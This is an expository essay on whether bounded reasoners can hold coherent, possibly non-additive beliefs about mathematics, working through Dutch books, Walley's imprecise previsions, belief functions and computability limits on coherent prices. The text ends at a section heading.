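# Should bounded reasoners about logic hold non-additive beliefs?

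## Why is it hard to have probabilities about mathematics?

Probability theory is the standard account of rational uncertainty. On the personal (or subjective) view, a probability measures how strongly a particular agent believes something, and the agent's willingness to bet reveals it. The usual examples are about the physical world, such as the next card or tomorrow's weather, but people are uncertain about mathematics too. Someone who knows the definition of pi can in principle work out any of its digits, yet will usually have no idea what the thousandth one is. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty. What the agent doesn't know follows from things it already accepts, so it doesn't need to observe anything more about the world to find out.

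In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any change to the theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

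### Prices and sure loss

The theory requires this much because of a betting argument by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. The argument starts from a possibility space, a set of cases exactly one of which is actual. For tomorrow's weather, the cases might be "rain" and "no rain". A gamble is a bounded payoff that depends on which case is actual. The simplest gamble is a bet on a sentence, which pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise. For each gamble, the agent names a prevision, a single price at which it will both buy and sell the gamble. Its probability for a sentence is its prevision for a bet on that sentence.

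Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, lay the argument out as a game. A bookie, whose beliefs are under test, announces the previsions. A gambler then picks finitely many of the gambles and sets a stake α for each, positive or negative. If the gamble X pays X(ω) in case ω, and the bookie's prevision for it is p(X), the bookie receives

α[X(ω) − p(X)]

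and the gambler receives the opposite amount. A positive stake makes the bookie a buyer of X and a negative one makes it a seller. The bookie faces a sure loss, or "Dutch book", if some choice of stakes costs it at least a fixed amount in every case. De Finetti called previsions coherent when no such choice exists. Since every gamble here has one exact price, "precise coherence" is a safer name: Peter Walley's later theory, in which buying and selling prices may differ, has a coherence condition of its own.

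A small example shows what precise coherence requires. Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that an agent prices A at 0.3, B at 0.4 and "A or B" at 0.8. The gambler sells the agent the bet on "A or B" for 0.8 and buys the other two bets from it for 0.7 in total. If either A or B is true, the agent collects 1 on "A or B" and pays out 1 on the true sentence. If neither is true, no bet pays, so the agent loses 0.1 in every case. If the agent had priced "A or B" at 0.6, the gambler would have reversed the trades and the agent would again have lost 0.1, so only a price of 0.7 is safe. Beliefs are additive when the values of two incompatible sentences sum to the value of their disjunction. De Finetti's argument is the classic reason for thinking that non-additive beliefs are a mistake.

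De Finetti also proved, more generally, that a set of previsions is precisely coherent if and only if each prevision is the expectation of its gamble under one common, finitely additive probability distribution over the possibility space. The agent can therefore price rain at 0.2 or at 0.9, provided that it prices "no rain" to match, but it has no freedom in how it prices mathematical statements.

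### The sixth decimal of pi

Pi begins 3.141592, so its sixth decimal is 2. An agent that remembers only the first five decimals has no reason to favour any digit for the sixth, so it seems reasonable for it to set a price of 0.1 on "the sixth decimal is 7".

The cases may differ in whether it rains, or in any number of other such matters, but the sixth decimal of pi is 2 in all of them. A bet on "it is 7" therefore pays 0 in every case. If the gambler sells the agent this bet at the agent's own price of 0.1, the agent receives 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 in every case. This single bet guarantees a loss, as it would at any price above 0.

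The agent can lose this way even if its prices are additive. Suppose it prices a bet on each of the ten digits at 0.1, so that the prices sum to 1. The gambler sells the agent the nine bets on wrong digits, which lose it 0.9, and buys the bet on 2 from it for 0.1. The agent has to pay out 1 on that bet, so it loses 1.8 in total. The gambler can also offer a single gamble that pays as many units as the digit. The agent's probabilities give this gamble an expectation of 4.5, but as Seidenfeld and colleagues point out, every prevision for it other than 2 is incoherent. If the agent buys the gamble at 4.5, it loses 2.5 in every case.

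The gambler has to know the digit to choose the right side of the bet, which may seem like cheating. An opponent as ignorant as the agent would not know whether to buy or sell. The agent still faces a sure loss, because the definition requires only that a losing combination of bets exists, even if no one could find it. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

The argument about one digit applies to every theorem. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives a version of precise coherence for sentences in a formal language. It requires that tautologies have probability 1, that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and that the probability of any sentence φ equal that of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ", for every ψ. The third condition is additivity again. If the axioms of arithmetic have probability 1, then so must any sentence φ that follows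 from them. A proof of φ uses finitely many axioms, whose conjunction also has probability 1. The conjunction of these axioms with "not φ" is a contradiction, so it has probability 0. By the third condition, the conjunction of these axioms with φ must have probability 1, and therefore so must φ.

Logicians use the term logical omniscience for this property of being certain of every logical consequence of what one accepts. According to a theorem that Yuan attributes to the logician Haim Gaifman, coherent probabilities that make a set of axioms certain correspond to probability distributions over the models of those axioms. A model is a mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. Provable sentences are true in every model, so an agent with such probabilities can be unsure only about sentences that hold in some models and fail in others. It cannot be unsure about the digits of pi, because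 the axioms settle them.

An agent also cannot keep its ignorance of mathematics separate from its probabilities for physical events. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a statistician who will draw a point at random from a circle with a square inscribed in it. The probability that the point lands in the square is the ratio of the two areas, which is 2/π. If the statistician knows pi only as far as 3.14159, the first four decimals of this probability must be 0.6366, but the next digit could be 1 or 2. Somebody then offers a bet on the point landing in the square at a price of 0.63662. The price is slightly too high, but the statistician would need the sixth decimal of pi to see this.

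### Acting before the answer is in

An agent with unlimited computing power would not object to any of this, but the agents considered here are bounded. They have limited time and memory, and can search for proofs only so far. The sixth decimal of pi is a convenient toy example because anyone can look it up. Yuan uses the 10^100th digit, which nobody has the resources to compute in a reasonable time. A program that runs through all proofs from given axioms will eventually reach every theorem, but without indicating in advance how long that will take, and if the axioms do not settle a sentence, the program may run forever. At any given moment, a bounded agent has proved only finitely many sentences and has left a great many unsettled.

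Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that an agent that is part of the world it acts on is normally bounded. Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside and can hold the whole game in mind, may be unsure which game it is but always knows how a given game would respond to a given input. Emmy lives inside her environment, so she must be smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. They list logical uncertainty, the problem of combining logic with probability, among the open problems that an agent like Emmy raises.

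An agent that withholds judgement until a proof arrives still has to make choices, since declining a bet is itself a choice with consequences. A mathematician has to decide this year whether to spend the next five on a conjecture, and waiting for someone to prove it is one of the options. Deciding whether to keep computing also requires probabilities, as Savage's example shows once numbers are added. Suppose an agent is offered, for 0.05, a bet that pays 1 if some remote digit of pi is 7. If it gives each digit a probability of 0.1, it expects to gain 0.05 by buying the bet without computing the digit. If it computed the digit first, it would buy only when the digit was 7, for an expected gain of 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The computation is therefore worth 0.045 to the agent, and it should not compute the digit if doing so costs more than that.

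This reasoning is sound, but every step relies on the probability 0.1, which precise coherence forbids. An agent that complied would already give probability 1 to the true digit, so it would learn nothing from the computation and have no reason to value it. We therefore cannot state, within the theory, the question Savage wanted to answer with it.

Mathematicians still hold graded opinions, and some are well founded. The prime number theorem suggests a probability of about 1/ln N that a large number N is prime, before anyone has checked it for divisors. For a number near 10^100, this is about 1 in 230. Opinions about famous conjectures have much less support.

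### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A recent case shows how wrong informed opinion about mathematics can be. A matrix is a rectangular array of numbers, and the textbook way of multiplying two matrices, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins. It is at least 2, because any method must produce all n² entries of the answer. Decades of work lowered the best known upper bound to 2.371177, according to the history in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026).

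The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is exactly 9/4, but many researchers expected it to be 2. Cohn and Umans (2003), in *A group-theoretic approach to fast matrix multiplication*, reported that this was widely believed. *Tensor Rank and Complexity* (2020) reports that experts in the field believed it too, though it adds that the result would be astounding. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, and Pass soon gave a separate proof that constructs the algorithm explicitly. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

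By the standard of precise coherence, anyone who put a positive price on "ω = 2" in 2003 was open to a sure loss, since the sentence was already false in every case. To avoid the loss, they would have needed the proof or another with the same conclusion. OpenAI's version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, runs to 592 modules and 257,771 lines. Go Check Yourself rebuilt it for *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), and two separate checking programs accepted it. It is hard to call someone irrational for not knowing such a proof in 2003.

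A single miss shows little, since a person who gives 0.9 to each of ten conjectures should expect about one of them to fail. Opinion was also not unanimous. When a colleague asked Strassen whether exponent 2 was achievable, he emphatically said no, according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). The case is still instructive because the confidence in 2 had so little support. Umans told Quanta Magazine that scientific and wishful thinking were hard to tell apart here, and that the appeal of 2 was its beauty. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in 2 and had doubted them. He had no strong argument for a larger value, but saw none for 2 either.

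De Finetti's test does not distinguish doubtful agents from confident ones. Prices of 0.9 and 0.4 on "ω = 2" both fail it, and so does the price of 0.1 on a digit of pi, which most people would call exactly right. A single price also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent might price "ω = 2" at 0.5 after weighing serious arguments on both sides, or because it had no arguments at all.

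### What could give way

If bounded agents are to have reasonable beliefs about mathematics, some part of de Finetti's argument has to change. One option is to change the possibility space. Several philosophers have replied to Savage by loosening the rules for what counts as a case, so that an agent's space may include a case in which the sixth decimal of pi is 7. Another option is to relax additivity, along with the single price that de Finetti's game imposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* surveys models of belief, including Walley's, that go beyond single probabilities and let an agent buy at one price and sell only at a higher one.

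Another option is to keep the prices as they are and change the standard for calling beliefs defective. In the theory of logical inductors, beliefs may allow losing bets that are too hard to find. They are defective only if an efficiently computable trader could make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. A theory could adopt more than one of these changes. The case for non-additive beliefs depends on whether giving up additivity does anything for the agent with its five decimals of pi that the other changes would not do with fewer drawbacks.

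## What are lower and upper previsions?

In de Finetti's game, the bookie names one price for each gamble and must both buy and sell at it. The theory of lower and upper previsions lets an agent buy at one price and sell at a higher one, as currency dealers do. The lower prevision of a gamble X, written L(X), is the highest price at which the agent will buy it, and the upper prevision, U(X), is the lowest price at which it will sell. Between these prices, the agent may trade but doesn't have to. An agent with no evidence about a sentence A can set L(A) = 0 and U(A) = 1, while an agent with plenty of evenly balanced evidence can put both prices close to 0.5.

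Selling X at some price is the same as buying −X at minus that price, so U(X) = −L(−X), and the theory can work with buying prices alone. For a bet on a sentence A, this gives U(A) = 1 − L(not A). L(X) is strictly a limit, so the agent will pay any amount below it but may or may not pay L(X) itself. Assuming that it does makes the arithmetic easier and changes nothing important.

### From Good to Walley

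The statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* connects him with a "black box" picture of belief. The box contains a precise probability function that the agent cannot inspect, and it outputs only comparisons, such as "X is more likely than Y". The intervals are the bounds that these comparisons place on the hidden probabilities. It is unclear from Good's writings whether he thought the hidden function was a real part of the agent's mind or just a convenience for calculation.

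The statistician Cedric Smith proposed separate buying and selling odds in 1961. De Finetti and Savage replied the next year that his proposal was "not fit for characterizing a new, weaker kind of coherent behavior". Wheeler (2021), in *Discounting Desirable Gambles*, warns readers not to treat that verdict as final. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, say that de Finetti's other remarks on the subject were few and mostly critical, and that he knew the theory only in an undeveloped form.

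Peter Williams axiomatized Smith's idea in 1975. He required even less of the agent than Smith had, only that it say whether it would accept a given gamble. According to Zaffalon and Miranda's *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), hardly anyone noticed Williams's work until Peter Walley built on it in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Williams's and Walley's theories differ mainly in how they treat infinite possibility spaces.

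Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, argues that it is misleading to read L and U as bounds on an unknown exact probability, because in most problems nobody can say what that probability would be. He reads them instead as prices that describe what the agent is disposed to do, and the rules for these prices have to follow from those dispositions.

### Avoiding sure loss

Take two sentences A and B that cannot both be true. The possibility space has three cases: A is true, B is true, or neither is. Suppose an agent will pay up to 0.4 for a bet on A and up to 0.5 for a bet on B, and has named no other prices. Its gains and losses are as follows.

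| Trade | A true | B true | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy A at 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Buy B at 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both purchases | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

Walley's minimum requirement is that no combination of purchases should guarantee a loss. For any finite list of gambles X₁, …, Xₙ that the agent has priced, and any multipliers λ₁, …, λₙ ≥ 0,

max over ω of Σ λᵢ[Xᵢ(ω) − L(Xᵢ)] ≥ 0.

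(With infinitely many cases, the maximum becomes a supremum.) This is de Finetti's condition, except that the multipliers, unlike his stakes, cannot be negative, because the agent has agreed only to buy.

The prices 0.4 and 0.5 pass because no mixture of the two bets loses in all three cases. Buying both bets, for example, loses 0.9 if neither sentence is true but gains 0.1 if either is. If the agent raised its price for A to 0.6, it would fail. It would pay 1.1 for the two bets and collect at most 1, so it would lose 0.1 if either sentence was true and 1.1 if neither was.

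### Coherence

Now suppose the agent also names a price of 0.7 for a bet on "A or B". This doesn't expose it to a sure loss, since paying less for a bet is never riskier than paying more. But a bet on A together with a bet on B pays exactly what a bet on "A or B" pays, and the agent will give 0.9 for the pair, so it has no reason to stop at 0.7.

Walley's coherence condition rules this out. It requires that for all priced gambles X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ and all multipliers λ₀, λ₁, …, λₙ ≥ 0,

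max over ω of { Σ λᵢ[Xᵢ(ω) − L(Xᵢ)] − λ₀[X₀(ω) − L(X₀)] } ≥ 0.

Setting λ₀ = 0 gives the condition for avoiding sure loss, so every coherent agent also avoids sure loss. To test the price of 0.7, let X₁ and X₂ be the bets on A and B, let X₀ be the bet on "A or B", and set every multiplier to 1. The payoffs cancel, leaving −0.9 + 0.7 = −0.2 in every case. The maximum is negative, so the prices are not coherent.

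Violating the weaker condition is the more serious failure, because an opponent can then take money from the agent whatever happens. An agent that is merely incoherent has understated its own commitments, and at worst it misses a purchase. For example, if somebody offers it the bet on "A or B" for 0.8, its stated price for that bet gives it no reason to accept, although its other two prices do. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, treats both failures as inconsistencies, but the difference between losing money and leaving a calculation undone may matter a good deal to an agent with little time to think.

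### Natural extension

The repair for an understated price is to work out what the other prices already imply. Walley's name for the result is the natural extension. For any gamble X, whether or not the agent has priced it, the natural extension E(X) is the highest μ for which some multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 satisfy

X(ω) − μ ≥ Σ λᵢ[Xᵢ(ω) − L(Xᵢ)] in every case ω.

The right side is a package of purchases that the agent accepts. The left side is the purchase of X at price μ, which does at least as well as the package in every case, so the agent should accept it too.

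With prices of 0.4 and 0.5 for A and B, one bet of each kind gives E(A or B) = 0.9. The same method yields a selling price for A, although the agent has only agreed to buy. Selling A at 0.5 loses 0.5 if A is true and gains 0.5 otherwise. Buying B at 0.5 gains 0.5 if B is true and loses 0.5 otherwise. The sale does better than the purchase if neither A nor B is true, and equally well in the other cases. The agent's upper prevision for A is therefore at most 0.5, and no package of bets brings it lower.

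For a less obvious gamble, let X pay 10 if A is true, 4 if B is true and 0 otherwise. If a and b are the numbers of bets on A and B in the package, finding E(X) is a linear program, that is, a search for the largest value of a quantity under linear constraints. Maximise μ subject to a, b ≥ 0 and

10 − μ ≥ 0.6a − 0.5b (A true)

4 − μ ≥ −0.4a + 0.5b (B true)

0 − μ ≥ −0.4a − 0.5b (neither).

The choice a = 10, b = 4 reproduces the payoff exactly, at a cost of 10 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5 = 6, so μ = 6 is achievable. No higher value is possible, because if we multiply the three constraints by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and add them, the right side cancels to zero, leaving 6 − μ ≥ 0.

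The program has one unknown for each priced gamble, plus μ, and one constraint for each case. With three cases, it can be solved by hand. Thirty logically independent sentences have 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion.

### Sets of probabilities

The weights 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 add up to 1 and form a probability distribution over the three cases. This happens because every linear program of this kind has a dual, a second linear program that optimizes over such distributions. The dual gives the lowest expectation of X among all distributions consistent with the agent's prices, meaning those that give A at least 0.4 and B at least 0.5. These distributions form a triangle, and since an expectation is linear, its lowest and highest values occur at the corners.

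| Corner | A | B | Neither | Expectation of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 6.4 |

The lowest expectation is 6, as before. The highest is 7, the price at which the agent's commitments oblige it to sell X. The probability of A ranges from 0.4 to 0.5, and the probability of "A or B" ranges from 0.9 to 1.

The philosopher Isaac Levi called a closed convex set of distributions, like this triangle, a credal set. (Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.) Walley proved that prices in general avoid sure loss exactly when at least one distribution gives every gamble an expectation no lower than its price. They are coherent exactly when there is a set of distributions over which each price is the lowest expectation of its gamble. Prices of 0.6 and 0.5 for two incompatible sentences fail the first test,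 since no distribution gives such sentences a total probability of 1.1. A price of 0.7 for "A or B" passes the first test, because the distributions in the triangle still satisfy all the prices, but it fails the second, because they all give that sentence at least 0.9.

Coherent prices need not be additive. In the example the agent will pay 0.4 for A and 0.5 for "not A", because U(A) = 0.5. It will pay 1 for "A or not A", which is 0.1 more than the sum. It could also raise its price for "A or B" from 0.9 to 0.95 and remain coherent, if it had some further reason to think that one of the two sentences is true. When an agent prices every gamble that it can form by adding and scaling others, coherence comes down to three conditions:

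- L(X) is at least the lowest payoff of X.
- L(cX) = cL(X) for every positive number c.
- L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y).

De Finetti's theory is the special case in which buying and selling prices coincide for every gamble, so the credal set contains one distribution. The inequality in the third condition then becomes an equality, and avoiding sure loss, coherence and de Finetti's own condition become the same requirement.

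### Desirable gambles

Williams's starting point, a plain list of the gambles an agent would accept, makes these results easier to see. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, calls a set D of desirable gambles coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- D1: if X never gains and sometimes loses, X is not in D.
- D2: if X never loses and sometimes gains, X is in D.
- D3: if X is in D, so is cX for every positive c.
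- D4: if X and Y are in D, so is X + Y.

We can recover prices from the set D by the rule L(X) = sup{c : X − c is in D}. The natural extension of a few accepted gambles is the smallest coherent set that contains them. In *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, Wheeler suggests reading D2, D3 and D4 as production rules that generate this set, much as rules of inference generate theorems from premises.

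If A and B stand for the bets themselves, the agent judges A − 0.4 and B − 0.5 desirable. By D4 their sum, (A or B) − 0.9, is also desirable. The selling price of A comes from adding B − 0.5 to a bet that pays 1 if neither sentence is true. D2 makes that bet desirable, and the total is 0.5 − A, which amounts to selling A at 0.5. By D3 and D4, 10(A − 0.4) + 4(B − 0.5) = X − 6 is desirable too. If the agent's buying price for A were 0.6, adding A − 0.6 to B − 0.5 would give (A or B) − 1.1, which loses in every case and so breaks D1. An agent with limited time might check D1 only for the combinations of bets it can get through.

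Axioms D3 and D4 hold only if the agent has linear utility, meaning that it values each further unit of payoff as much as the last. Walley and de Finetti both assume this, but Wheeler thinks the case for it is weak. An agent that refused to combine bets it accepts separately would not have to conclude that "A or B" is worth 0.9, but de Finetti's argument for additive probabilities would not apply to it either.

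A set of desirable gambles can also contain information that prices leave out. It can distinguish "X is better than Y" from "X is at least as good as Y", and it still gives definite answers when the agent learns something it had given probability zero.

### Capacities and the Choquet integral

A different tradition starts from events and gives each one a number. A capacity ν is a function on events with ν(nothing) = 0 and ν(everything) = 1 that never falls as an event grows. This is a very loose condition. Setting ν(A) = 0.4, ν(B) = 0.5 and ν(A or B) = 0.7 satisfies it, and so would ν(A) = ν(B) = 0.6, which as buying prices lead to a sure loss. More useful are the 2-monotone capacities, which satisfy

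ν(E or F) + ν(E and F) ≥ ν(E) + ν(F)

for all events E and F. Every 2-monotone capacity is a coherent set of buying prices for bets on events.

Belief functions satisfy the analogous inequalities for any number of events at once. On a finite space there is a simpler test. To each event E, assign the mass

m(E) = Σ (−1)^|E∖F| ν(F), summed over all events F inside E,

where |E∖F| counts the cases that are in E but not in F. This is the Möbius inverse of ν, and ν is a belief function exactly when no mass is negative. In the example, the natural extension has mass 0.4 on A, 0.5 on B and 0.1 on the whole space, so it is a belief function. The last 0.1 is belief that the agent has not committed to anything more specific than "one of the three cases". The buying price of an event is the total mass inside it, and the selling price is the total mass that overlaps it, which for A is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.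 In the theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, ν(E) measures how far the evidence supports E.

Not all 2-monotone capacities are belief functions. In *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, Miranda (2025) takes the lowest probability of each event over three distributions on three cases: (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). This lowest probability is 0.2 for each single case and 0.6 for each pair, so the whole space has a mass of −0.2, and a belief function can't have negative masses.

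To average a payoff with respect to a capacity, mathematicians use the Choquet integral. It begins with the lowest payoff, which is certain, and goes up one level at a time, multiplying each increase by the capacity of the event that the payoff reaches that level. The gamble X starts at 0, rises by 4 if A or B is true, and rises by another 6 if A is true:

4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.0.

This equals the lowest expectation over the credal set. Choquet expected utility, a decision rule, ranks acts by this integral. If the agent had used its unrevised value of 0.7 for "A or B", the integral would have been 5.2, although its prices for the two separate bets already commit it to paying 6.

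The agreement holds for every gamble exactly when the capacity is 2-monotone and the credal set contains all the distributions that give each event at least its capacity. Coherent buying prices for events are always 2-monotone when there are only three possible outcomes, but not always when there are four, as Walley shows with two tosses of a coin. Each toss is fair, but the agent has no idea how they are connected. Someone may place the coin the second time so that it copies the first result or reverses it. The lowest probability of "at least one head" is ½, if the second toss copies the first. The lowest probability of "two heads" is 0, if the second reverses the first. The Choquet integral of the number of heads is therefore ½ + 0 = ½. But the expected number of heads is 1 under every distribution in the set, since both tosses are fair. The integral is too low because it combines the worst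 case for one event with the worst case for another, and the two cannot happen together.

The Choquet integral can also fail to give the lowest expectation when the capacity is 2-monotone, if the credal set is smaller than the set of all distributions the capacity permits. In another of Walley's examples, someone judges that a football team is at least as likely not to win as to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The lowest probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss are then 1/3, 1/4 and 0, and the highest are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. A gamble that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a draw must have an expectation of at least 0, because a win is at least as likely as a draw. The Choquet integral gives −1/6 because it uses only the bounds on the probabilities of events, which also permit a distribution with win 1/3, draw 1/2 and loss 1/6, even though that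 distribution contradicts the judgement that a win is at least as likely as a draw. Walley starts from gambles mainly because two different credal sets can give the same bounds for every event but different prices for a gamble. This cannot happen with single probabilities, since the probabilities of events determine every expectation.

Walley and Miranda disagree about how often the shortcut works in practice. Walley wrote in 1999 that most of the coherent models he had met in applications were not 2-monotone, while Miranda said in a 2025 lecture that almost all models in the literature are. They may have different models in mind. Many of the standard families are 2-monotone by construction, but Walley observes that models built from comparative judgements, like those about the football match, are less likely to be 2-monotone as the number of cases grows.

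### Why leave a gap between the prices?

Miranda's survey gives two kinds of reason for imprecision, indeterminacy and incompleteness. Indeterminacy means that the agent really has no preference between two bets, though it doesn't regard them as equal. The cause may be a lack of information, as when someone asks you for the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn of coloured balls and tells you nothing else about it. The cause may also be conflict within the information or among the agent's own beliefs. Incompleteness means that the agent has not worked out its probabilities very precisely, because it lacks insight into its own beliefs, lacks a method of assessing them, or has reached its computational limits.

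Walley's theory, as Miranda summarises it, treats limited computation as a reason why an assessment is unfinished. In his 1996 paper, Walley attributes imprecision mainly to incomplete or conflicting information, and adds that the person judging the football match may lack expertise in assessing probabilities. The *Historical appendix* attributes Good's intervals to imperfect introspection and does not mention limited computing power. However, the philosopher Richard Bradley, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, lists bounded reasoning among the sources of imprecision.

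For beliefs about mathematics, it matters a good deal which of these reasons applies. According to the Encyclopedia, defenders of single probabilities think that only a lack of computing power and self-knowledge keeps people from having precise beliefs. Defenders of imprecision reply that even an agent without these limits should sometimes have imprecise beliefs, because its evidence may be too poor to support precise ones. That reply works for urns and football matches, but it does not obviously work for a digit of pi, since an agent that accepts the axioms of arithmetic already has all the evidence it needs and lacks only the computation.

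Limited computation also matters in Walley's theory after the agent has named its prices, because the linear program for natural extension becomes impractical when there are too many judgements. One remedy he considers is to replace it with simpler formulas that use a few judgements at a time and give a lower bound on each buying price and an upper bound on each selling price. These bounds are valid but less precise. An agent that only compared "A or B" with each of its parts would notice that a bet on "A or B" is worth at least as much as a bet on B, and would price it at 0.5 instead of 0.9. Its prices would avoid sure loss but would not be coherent.

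## Do lower and upper previsions excuse a reasoner from knowing every theorem?

Lower and upper previsions let an agent set different prices for buying and selling a bet. An agent that knows only five decimals of pi could express its ignorance of the next one by offering to buy a bet on "the sixth decimal is 7" at 0 and sell it at 1. Walley's coherence condition forbids these prices because the sentence is false in every possible case, so every distribution in a credal set gives it probability 0. The lowest and highest probabilities are then both 0, and the agent should be willing to sell the bet at any price above 0.

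Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane state in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012) that upper and lower previsions do not resolve Savage's challenge. Their claim is right about coherence, but separating buying prices from selling prices does help a bounded agent meet the weaker requirement of avoiding sure loss, though with a serious drawback.

### Theorems hold in every case

We can take the possibility space for all of arithmetic to be the set of completions of Peano arithmetic, the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. A completion is a consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms and, for every sentence φ of arithmetic, either φ or "not φ". A bet on φ pays 1 in the completions that contain φ and 0 in the others.

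If Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ belongs to every completion and the bet always pays 1. With this bet as X₀, a multiplier of 1, and no other gambles, Walley's inequality for coherence becomes −[1 − L(φ)] ≥ 0, so L(φ) must be at least 1. Paying more than 1 for the bet would guarantee a loss, so L(φ) = 1. If Peano arithmetic proves "not φ", then L(not φ) = 1 and U(φ) = 1 − L(not φ) = 0.

Kurt Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes some sentences. Such a sentence belongs to some completions and not to others, so an agent may coherently set a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 1 for a bet on it. Intervals can therefore express ignorance about sentences that the axioms leave open, but not about a digit of pi, which the axioms settle.

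### A sentence about its own price

Perhaps a program could produce coherent prices if it had enough time. Suppose a program takes any sentence φ and any error bound ε > 0, and after finitely many steps returns a fraction within ε of L(φ). Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence σ that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "q is at most 1/2", where q is the program's answer when asked for L(σ) to within 1/4.

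The program run that produced q is a finite calculation, so Peano arithmetic can verify it step by step. If q is at most 1/2, Peano arithmetic therefore proves σ. Coherence then requires a buying price of 1 for σ, but the agent's price is at most 3/4.

If q is more than 1/2, Peano arithmetic also proves that, so it refutes σ. The agent's buying price for σ is then at least 1/4, but coherence requires it to be 0.

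No computable lower prevision on all the sentences of arithmetic is coherent, however long the program is given to run. This follows from the inseparability of theorems and refutable sentences, which means that no algorithm can sort sentences into two groups with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other. An agent with computable coherent prices could do this by rounding them to 0 or 1. The argument combines standard facts about coherence and computability, but it does not seem to have been published in this form.

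It also uses very little of Walley's theory, only that a certain event has price 1 and an impossible event has price 0. Every capacity has these two values by definition. So even if a computable agent gave up additivity, and even the requirement that its prices avoid sure loss, those prices would still not form a capacity over the completions of arithmetic.

### How near can a program come?

In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any logic of induction. The logic's language should be rich enough for science, which requires at least arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. They find that the two demands conflict, and that how severely they conflict depends on which sentences the agent must be certain of.

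The strictest version comes from Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, in which the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it. This condition, which seems natural if 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are, requires an agent certain of each instance of a general law to be certain of the law, whether or not anyone can prove it. Applied step by step, it forces probability 1 on every truth of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out all its truths, so no formula can define these probabilities and no program can compute them. Gaifman and Snir responded by requiring only that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the arithmetic that made the language rich.

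A milder version drops the limit condition and requires only that theorems get probability 1 and that probabilities add for sentences that Peano arithmetic proves incompatible. Such probabilities are definable. One construction goes through all sentences in a fixed order, keeping each one that is consistent with the axioms and everything kept so far, and otherwise keeping its negation. The result is a completion, and the agent can give probability 1 to the sentences in it and 0 to the rest. A weighted average of several such completions gives less extreme probabilities. A program can approach these values by assuming that a sentence is consistent until it finds a contradiction. Its answer for each sentence eventually stops changing, but nothing indicates when. Mercier and colleagues write that, for finite beings, coming close to a computable assignment is no better than falling far short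 of one.

They then prove that nobody can do better with additive probabilities. If these were computable, a program could go through the sentences in order, keeping either each sentence or its negation so that everything kept so far has positive joint probability. The result would be a computable completion, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The proof uses additivity only to guarantee that at least one of the two choices has positive probability. Coherent selling prices guarantee the same thing, since U(A) ≤ U(A and B) + U(A and not B), so the proof also works for intervals.

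Intervals do better if a program only has to approach the beliefs from below. Mercier and colleagues consider functions that allow this, where the program can report a lower bound at each stage and the bounds rise toward the true value. No additive probability of the required kind can be approached this way. A rising lower bound for "not φ" gives a falling upper bound for φ, so the program would close in on the probability of φ from both sides and could compute it after all. But buying prices for φ and "not φ" do not have to sum to 1. Let L(φ) be 1 if φ is a theorem and 0 if it is not. L is coherent because L(φ) is the lowest probability that φ receives across all completions. An agent can approach L from below by starting every buying price at 0 and raising a price to 1 when it finds a proof, so no price is ever too high.

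### Safe prices

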